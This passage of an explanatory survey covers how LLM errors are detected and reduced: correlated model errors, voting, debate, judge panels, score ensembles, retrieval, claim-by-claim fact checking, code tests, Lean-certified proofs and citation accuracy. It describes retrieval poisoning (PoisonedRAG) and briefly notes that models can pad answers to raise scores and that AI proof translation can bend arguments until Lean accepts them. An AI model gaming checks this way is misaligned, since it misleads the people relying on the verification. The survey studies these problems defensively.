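Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

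### Voting on answers

Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

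That 98.4% is the limit for any method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to one model. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation between pairs of models does not determine this limit. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and each gets two wrong. In pool A, a different pair of models fails on each of the first three questions, and all three models get the last one right. In pool B, a different model fails alone on each of the first three questions, and all three fail on the last one. Any two models share one error in either pool, so the correlations are the same. But perfect selection gets all four questions right in pool A and only three in pool B, while a majority vote gets one right in pool A and three in pool B.

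Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though 17 is a small number to estimate from.

The improvement possible below this limit was also hard to achieve. In a smaller pool of 15 models, the best one scored 92.3% on a mix of easier tests, and perfect selection for each question would have raised the score to 96.7%. Chen built four routers that read each question and picked a model to answer it. The best router recovered 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero, and one did much worse than always using the best model. It seems hard to predict from the question alone which model will answer correctly.

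A user can estimate the largest possible gain in accuracy from voting or routing before building anything. On a set of graded questions, it is the share that at least one model gets right minus the accuracy of the best single model. For Colombian law, this is 98.4 − 90.5, or 7.9 percentage points. If that gain would not justify the extra requests, there is no reason to try either method.

### Checking with a second model, and debate

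Using a second model only to check the first takes less computation. The second model can answer the question independently, and if the answers conflict, at least one is probably wrong. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also samples the first model repeatedly, then takes a weighted average of how well the first model's answers agree with one another and with the second model's. This requires only text from both models.

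The second model can also score the first model's answer without writing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) computes the answer's perplexity from the probabilities the second model assigns to its tokens, and treats high perplexity as a sign of error. This takes one pass through the second model and no labeled examples. Only the second model's token probabilities are needed, so a user can run an open-weight model to check an answer from a closed one. The method targets confident errors, but it would still miss an error to which both models assign high probability.

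Debate lets the models respond to each other. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which follows 2023 work by Yilun Du and colleagues. Each model first answers the question and explains its reasoning. In each later round, it receives the other models' responses and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. Three models that debate for two further rounds write nine responses instead of three, and the later prompts are longer because they contain earlier responses.

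Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tested voting and discussion separately and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains, raising the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. Discussion can also remove the independence that makes a vote useful. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes debate as expensive and notes that the models can settle on a wrong answer under pressure from one another. Debate can do better than Chen's limit only if the discussion produces a correct answer that no model gave at the start.

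### Panels of LLM judges

Judges share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They performed entailment tests on 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the answer key was the most common label among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, *φ*, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as *k* judges:

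effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For nine judges this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges provide 90% of what all nine do.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The pairs were hard because Kohli drew two-thirds of them from those on which people disagreed moderately or strongly. Methods that give more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they had the correct answers.

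The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a user does not know in advance which judge will be best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel still offers some protection against choosing a poor one.

The overlap comes partly from biases that judges share. Kohli's judges tended to see contradictions that people did not. When all nine were wrong, "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistaken labels, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the pairs. A panel with this bias would reject some claims that their sources support.

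Gorbett and colleagues found that models were biased toward "yes" when asked directly whether claims were true. In just over half the model pairs they tested, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%. Their proposed check needs no answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both is wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. After correction for the bias toward "yes", this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect the rest because at least one model answered consistently, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

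Judges also tend to favor answers like their own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, that judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers with known labels.

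The order of options can also create false agreement. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and showed that part of a model's agreement with itself came from a preference for certain positions. A user who asks a judge to choose between answers can vary their order and see whether the verdict changes.

### Combining scores from different detectors

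Combining detector scores has worked better than voting, partly because the user can tune the combination on labeled examples. Bouchard and Chauhan developed and released UQLM, a software package for this that includes scores from repeated sampling, token probabilities and LLM judges.

The suite first converts every score, such as a judge's rating out of 100, to a scale from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more confidence. The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The user supplies answers graded as right or wrong, and software searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. The software also chooses a cutoff below which it flags an answer. It can optimize the weights for AUROC and then choose the cutoff, or choose both together for the best F1, a measure that balances precision and recall.

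Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for agreement with other samples, 0.2 for its least probable token and 0.3 from a judge, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.45 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.58. With a cutoff of 0.6, the software would flag the answer even though the samples largely agreed.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the suite on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two each of arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and factual questions with open answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than any of its components in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher F1 in 16. Among the components, a sampling method did best in 11 cases, a judge in eight and token probabilities in five. Judges generally did better on datasets whose questions they could answer themselves, which gives users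 a practical way to choose a judge.

A follow-up by Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used newer models and added code and long answers. The best ensemble beat the best single scorer in 30 of 32 settings. As few as 100 labeled answers often sufficed for training, and ensembles trained on one dataset lost at most three percentage points of AUROC when applied to another dataset from the same field. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to factual questions. The ensembles were well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of no more than six percentage points.

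### What more access adds, and what it costs

Votes, judge panels and debate work with black-box access to each model. Score ensembles can also work with black-box access, but token probabilities improve them. The table gives averages of Chauhan and colleagues' AUROC figures over four models and five short-answer datasets.

| Scores available | Best single scorer | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from one answer | 72.2% | 72.9% |
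| Text of repeated answers | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| Full set, including scores that use both | 78.8% | 81.9% |

Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single scorer using the test answers and reported the best of four ways to combine scores, so the results in both columns are somewhat inflated. On these averages, a black-box ensemble only equals the best single scorer from the full set, although they describe black-box ensembles as nearly as effective as full ones. Combining the six scores based on token probabilities alone gains almost nothing, probably because they all summarize the same numbers.

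Token probabilities help most when a model's answers hardly vary. In earlier tests by Bouchard and Chauhan, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its answers almost exactly on both multiple-choice datasets, and scores based on sampling had an AUROC of only 46% to 56%. On one of these datasets, a score based on the average token probability reached 93%. A judge can also help in such cases, and is often the only choice when an interface no longer returns probabilities.

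The benefit of hidden states is less clear, because Chauhan and colleagues tested only closed models. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when their verdicts were read from text, and 9.1% when they were read from hidden states. The share fell because the verdicts were more accurate, not because the models' errors were more independent. They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had accepted. Its AUROC was 82% on familiar datasets and about 65% on new ones. Using one model's hidden states worked as well as using both models'.

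These methods differ more in the requests and labeled data they need than in how much they improve results. A nine-judge panel needs nine requests for every answer it checks and is equivalent to about two independent votes. A score ensemble based on sampling needs ten or more extra answers, as well as the labeled set, and improves AUROC by about three percentage points over its best component. But finding the best single scorer for a task also requires that labeled set, and a user who already runs the scorers can combine them with almost no extra computation.

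## Checking claims against retrieved evidence and formal rules

Repeated samples, votes and judge panels all compare model outputs with each other, so they miss errors that the models share. Evidence from outside the models can catch some of these. A document may give the right date even when every model gives the wrong one, and a program can test some outputs, such as code and mathematical proofs. These checks need only black-box access to the model that wrote the answer.

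### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the evidence before the model answers. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, often a few hundred words each. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and the software stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Many systems also search for matching keywords, which helps with names and numbers. The software then puts the best few passages into the prompt, usually with an instruction to answer only from them.

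Checking an answer against retrieved passages turns a question of factuality partly into one of faithfulness to those passages. If the passages are true and the answer follows from them, the answer is true. An entailment test can check whether the answer follows without subject knowledge. The truth of the passages is still a question of factuality, but a person can at least read them, see who published them and compare them with other sources.

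Suppose, for example, that the search finds a correct passage for 90% of questions and the model uses it properly 95% of the time. The model then answers 85.5% of all questions correctly from the passages. For the other 10%, it relies on what it learned in training and is right 40% of the time, which adds 4 points, for a total of 89.5%. Using every correct passage properly would raise the total by 4.5 points, and finding a correct passage for every question would raise it by 5.5, so a developer would want to know which part is failing before trying to fix either.

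### Where retrieval goes wrong

The search may find nothing relevant, either because the collection lacks the answer or because the question and the passage use different words. The model should then abstain, but irrelevant passages can make it more likely to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the open model Gemma answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no documents, and about 66% with documents that did not contain enough information.

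The search may also find a passage that is relevant but wrong. A question about the first Moon landing could bring up an article with a misprinted year, or one about Apollo 8. Somebody may also have planted the passage, writing it to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it and to state a false answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five such texts per question to a database of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted 90% of the time. An entailment test against the same passages would approve these answers, because the passages support them. Some developers train models on misleading passages to make the models more resistant to them.

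Finally, the model may receive the right passage but ignore or misread it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported that such hallucinations remained frequent even in leading models.

A developer can often separate these failures by saving the retrieved passages with each answer. If the passages lack the correct fact, either the search missed it or the collection doesn't contain it. If one passage contains the fact, the developer can ask again with only that passage in the prompt. A second wrong answer suggests that the model misread the passage, and a correct one suggests that the other passages distracted it.

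### How much retrieval reduces errors

In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested models on 7,663 exam and research questions, with and without retrieved medical texts. Retrieval raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60.7% to 71.6% and GPT-4's from 73.4% to 80.0%, removing about a quarter of each model's errors.

Errors also persisted in commercial legal tools that used retrieval. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, wrote more than 200 legal questions, fixed their analysis plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The researchers counted a true-sounding statement of law as a hallucination if the cited case did not support it. Legal questions are hard for a similarity search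 because a case with similar facts may come from the wrong jurisdiction or may have been overruled.

Both studies used models that are more than two years old, so the rates are probably out of date. The difficulty of finding the right passage depends less on the model, and a better model can't recover a case that the search missed.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Retrieval can also come after the answer. Most systems for this follow the same steps, and a short example makes them easier to see. Suppose a model writes:

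"Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969. Its commander, Neil Armstrong, was a Navy veteran born in Ohio. He spent about six hours walking on the surface."

A language model first splits the text into single claims, because one sentence can be partly right. It also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "He" with "Neil Armstrong" and "the surface" with "the Moon's surface". Without this step, a search for "He spent about six hours walking" would find nothing useful. The software then searches for evidence on each claim and uses an entailment test to check whether the evidence supports it.

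| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969 | Landed July 20, 1969 | Supported |
| Neil Armstrong commanded Apollo 11 | Names him as commander | Supported |
| Neil Armstrong was a Navy veteran | Flew Navy jets in the Korean War | Supported |
| Neil Armstrong was born in Ohio | Born near Wapakoneta, Ohio | Supported |
| Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon's surface for about six hours | The moonwalk lasted about two and a half hours | Contradicted |

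Four of the five claims have support, so the answer scores 80%. If the search had found nothing about Armstrong's Navy service, the score would have dropped to 60%, even though the claim is true. Systems differ in how they treat claims for which they find no evidence. The claim checker in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has separate labels for unverifiable, irrelevant and non-factual claims, but only "supported" counts in a claim's favor. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes retrieval-based detection as extremely sensitive to the quality of its outside sources.

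The score also depends on how the software splits the text into claims. If it had treated each sentence as one claim, two of three would have had support, or 67%. If it had split the first sentence into three claims (that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, that it landed in July and that it landed in 1969), the score would have been six of seven, or 86%. The text has the same single error in every case, so scores from systems that split text differently are not comparable. A model can also raise its score by padding an answer with easy facts.

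A splitter can also change the meaning of the text it splits. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the resulting claims may be true without representing what the model wrote. If the splitter corrected the length of the moonwalk to "two and a half hours", the flawed answer above would score 100%. Such changes seem to be rare with good splitters. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand and found one that misstated the original. Another 13, or 3.2%, were accurate but could not be understood alone.

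### From FActScore to current pipelines

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach standard with *FActScore*. They split biographies written by language models into short facts and checked each against Wikipedia. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. People did the checking at first, and an automated version then estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points. Individual verdicts can be less accurate than this suggests, because the overall score is an average over many biographies, and wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out.

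*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, a system that checks facts against web search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes several search queries for each fact and judges whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76, so the human labels were a poor standard for measuring its accuracy.

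They also added a form of recall, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. The user chooses *K*, the number of supported facts a good answer should contain. If *S* facts have support and *N* do not, precision is *S*/(*S* + *N*), and recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1. The score, F1@*K*, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With *K* = 10, the Apollo answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.53.

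Later systems mostly improve a single step. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out opinions and advice, and DnDScore focuses on making each claim understandable on its own. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and reads longer stretches of each source, because search snippets often omit the relevant sentence. It also skips the search for some claims when its model is confident. This saves money, but the skipped claims could include mistakes that the model always makes, which outside evidence is most useful for catching.

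### How accurate the verifiers are

One way to test a verifier is to plant errors in the answers it checks. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and measured whether each method's score fell accordingly. Methods with explicit steps for computing factual correctness tracked the errors much better than the others. Splitting answers into claims with an open model and checking them with a small, dedicated entailment model also performed well, and cost less than pipelines based on the commercial GPT-4o-mini.

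Leading models now judge factual consistency about as well as the available human labels can measure. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels 91% of the time, at 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question. The annotators' majority agreement rate was 92%. Errors still accumulate over a long answer. If each verdict has a 91% chance of being right and errors are independent, all five verdicts on the Apollo answer would be right 62% of the time, and all the verdicts on an answer with 20 claims would be right 15% of the time.

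Verifiers do better when they have the right evidence. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM judge the correct answer and the evidence for it. Human annotators agreed with 97.4% of its "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of its other labels. A verifier in normal use has to find its own evidence, so much of the remaining difficulty is probably in finding it. Su and colleagues also found that combining evidence with signals from the model worked better than using either alone.

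### Grounding benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks measure faithfulness by giving a model a document and checking whether the document supports its answer. FACTS Grounding, one of the best known, has 860 test items. According to *Thomson* (2026), three LLM judges first decide whether the response addresses the request, which prevents a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing. The response passes this step if at least one judge approves it. Each judge then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the document supports the response. *Thomson* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges.

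Small models can do well on this test. *MARCH* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to check its own answers, and one version placed just behind the top Gemini 2.5 and 1.5 Flash models on the public leaderboard and ahead of GPT-4o. Although those models are now old, the result suggests that staying within a document requires much less capability than knowing the facts in it.

Vectara runs another widely used leaderboard, which tests how often models hallucinate when summarizing articles. It replaced the original dataset because the best models' scores had become too close to tell them apart. The original leaderboard used a small detection model to grade the summaries. A newer grader, FaithJudge, is an LLM judge that is also given human-labeled hallucinations from other models' responses to the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports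 that this method agrees notably better with human judgment. However, it requires labeled examples for every article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than everyday checking.

A high grounding score is weak evidence of how well a whole RAG system will perform. The benchmark supplies the document the model needs, so it measures misreading but not retrieval failures.

### Correcting an answer after checking it

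A system can also repair the answer once it has found the errors. *RARR: Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this with prompts and a search engine. A model writes questions about the draft, such as "How long did Neil Armstrong walk on the Moon?" For each question, the system retrieves evidence and asks a model whether it disagrees with the draft. If so, a model rewrites the draft, changing as little as possible. The system rejects edits that change too much, and returns the new text with a list of the evidence.

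Gao and colleagues scored the result on how well the evidence supported it and how much of the original it preserved. Both scores are necessary, because a system could get a perfect support score by replacing the whole draft with a quotation. In the Apollo answer, RARR should change "six hours" to "two and a half hours" and leave the rest alone. But it edits only where it finds disagreement, so an invented detail that no source mentions would stay in the answer.

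Some later systems delete doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives each claim, *c*, in the answer to question *x* this score:

*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)]₊

Here sim is the similarity between two texts' vectors, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim gives the claim a score of 0.72, and the claim's final score is the highest from any document. The system deletes claims that score below a cutoff, which it sets using labeled answers to achieve a chosen error rate. That rate should hold only for new questions similar to those with labeled answers.

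Scoring a new answer this way is fast because it takes no LLM judge. But similarity is a poor substitute for an entailment test. The false claim "Armstrong walked on the Moon for six hours" is very similar to a passage that gives the correct time, so it would probably score higher than a true claim about his childhood. A cutoff strict enough to remove the false claim might also remove many true ones.

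### Testing code

When a model writes code, a program can check the code by running it. The user or developer writes tests, each with an input and the expected output, and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Unlike an LLM judge's verdict, a test result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks.

Passing tests shows only that the code works on the inputs tested. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but gives the wrong answer for 1900. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave a popular benchmark 80 times as many tests, and the share of solutions that passed fell by up to 29%. If the model also writes the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as the code.

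### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a precise language. Its core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel needs only the file, so the check is the same whether the proof was written by a person or by a model that only one company can use.

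The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 is a good example. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed it in the late 2000s, as part of a study of when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

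*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The conjecture was that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's values and *d* is its degree. It implies that, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer.

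The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) used a non-public Anthropic model in its research system, which found a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean verified the proof. Because the model was not public, an outside mathematician could not have used methods that read its probabilities or hidden states, or even sampled from it repeatedly. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Four of those experts explained the argument in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), published the day after PSI's announcement.

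Proofs are often formally certified long before people understand them. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) observed in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody appeared to have understood any of the proofs yet.

### What a Lean certificate covers

As Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement fails because Lean counts 0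 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof for Lean to accept. A statement accidentally made too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0. A statement that checks whether the difference is zero, rather than whether the two sides are equal, therefore accepts 3 and 3 as primes that add up to 20. The proof passed all six kernel checks, but the pair was wrong for every one of the 999,998 even numbers tested except 6.

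A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such problems in a short statement, but some statements are very long. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 additional lines because Lean's standard library lacked the necessary definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the critical ones carefully.

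Sometimes the Lean file proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Xena found this for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have thought so.

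Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the certificate may not apply to the written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof cannot rely on the certificate for it.

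The remaining checks are more mechanical. Someone has to compile the code, which can require a powerful machine. An attempt described in Xena to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as 17.4 million lines. The user should also list the axioms the proof depends on, since an added axiom could assume the conclusion, and run a second, independently written kernel in case the first has a bug. A bug in Lean's kernel came to light in 2026.

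*The Footprint Moved* describes how the website Artificial Wasteland applied these checks to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean release. The descriptions written for readers were a bigger problem than the proofs, because thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Readers can also exaggerate what a correct theorem means. After PSI announced its theorem, which had been checked in Lean, a computer scientist told his large social media following that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Checking that claim took someone who knew the field. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it does not affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers.

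## Citations: how they are produced and how often they support the text

A citation should save readers the work of finding evidence for a claim by naming a source that supports it. But the source may not exist, or it may exist and not support the claim. The second problem is harder to notice because a reader may take a working link as proof without reading the source.

### Ways to attach a citation without retraining

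The simplest way to get citations is to prompt the model to name a source after every factual sentence. The model writes the citations as ordinary text. This needs only black-box access. If the prompt contains no documents and the model cannot search, it has to produce titles and web addresses from what it learned in training, and it may invent them.

Retrieval makes citing easier, because the model can cite a numbered passage in its prompt instead of recalling a source. RAG doesn't produce citations by itself, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, so the developer has to ask for them. Even then, the model can cite a number that matches no passage, put the right number on the wrong sentence, or leave a sentence without a citation. Developers can also fine-tune models to cite better.

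A separate program can also add citations after the model has finished writing. It searches for evidence on each sentence, as a claim checker does, and attaches a passage that passes the entailment test. This works on text from any model, or from a person, because the program needs only the text and a collection of documents. It can't invent a source, since it chooses from real ones. But if the search misses the right passage, a true sentence stays uncited, and if the entailment test is wrong, the sentence gets a bad citation. The program also searches for passages that agree with the sentence, so when the sentence is false, it may cite the one unreliable page that repeats the error. Even when a passage supports the sentence, that doesn't show that the model used it.

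Some companies build citation into the interface. Anthropic's guide *Citations* describes one such feature. The customer sends documents along with the question and turns citations on. Software splits the documents into sentences before the model reads them. The model marks its citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each one into the cited text and a pointer to its location. The pointer is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF. In the guide's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer about the grass includes a pointer to characters 0 to 20, which contain the first sentence.

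This too needs only black-box access, but the provider has to offer the feature. All of Anthropic's active models support it. In a tutorial, Anthropic says the feature never points to a document or location the customer did not supply, which rules out invented sources. Anthropic also reports better citation recall and precision than with prompting alone, but gives no figures.

The pointer can still lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. The smallest passage the feature cites in ordinary text is a sentence, and one such as "It doubled the following year" means little without the sentence before it. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. It also doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim, and a prompt for only structured data may produce few or none.

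The tutorial also contains an example of an uncited claim. A customer of a made-up pet shop asks for a tracking number. The answer cites two sentences from the shop's help pages, which explain that the number arrives by email once the order ships. It then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. This guess is reasonable, but no help page could support it, and a reader who saw the two citations above it might not notice that it has none.

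Most research systems cite less precisely than this. In the review by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, and 12% cited single sentences. A reader given a citation to a 40-page document still has to find the relevant passage.

### Recall and precision in a four-sentence answer

Suppose a model writes this short answer about Marie Curie, with citations to three sources:

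| Sentence | Source cited | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Biography | Both facts |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | Biography | She shared the prize with Pierre Curie |
| | Article on Becquerel | Becquerel received half of the 1903 prize |
| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | History of radium | Her work on radium, but no mention of the prize |
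| She died in France in 1934. | None | |

All four sentences are true and need support. The biography supports the first sentence. The biography and the Becquerel article together support the second, although neither is enough alone. The other two sentences have no support, so citation recall is two out of four, or 50%.

Precision depends on how the grader treats partial support. The answer contains four citations. The one for Curie's birth supports its whole sentence, the two for the 1903 prize each support part of their sentence, and the one to the history of radium does not support its sentence. Precision is 25% if the grader accepts only full support and 75% if partial support also counts. A published precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the grading rule.

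As in the Moon answer, dropping a bad citation raises precision but not recall. A system that cites only when its confidence is high can therefore have excellent precision even if most of its text has no support, so audits should report both numbers.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A cited source may not exist, like an invented biography of Curie. It may exist but cover another subject, like a page about Warsaw's trams. It may also be relevant but not support the claim, like the history of radium, or support only part of it, like the biography cited for the 1903 prize.

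Some of these failures are harder to detect than others. A program can test whether a link opens, and a reader can usually spot an off-topic page at a glance. But someone has to read a relevant page to find that it lacks the claim, and compare the details to find that it supports only half of it. Audits also count different failures, which is one reason their error rates vary so much.

### Sources that do not exist

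Invented sources have caused the most visible harm in court. In late 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct, after the court discovered AI-generated legal authorities in a brief from the previous year. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

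Cases of suspected AI-invented citations have become common. Matthew Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his British collection had reached 100 entries in October. He had known of two or three cases in February 2025. Some entries are suspected or disputed, so AI did not necessarily invent the citations in all 100. Lee provisionally classed 64% of the entries as involving people and companies without lawyers, a category that also includes lawyers representing themselves, and 18% as involving lawyers and law firms.

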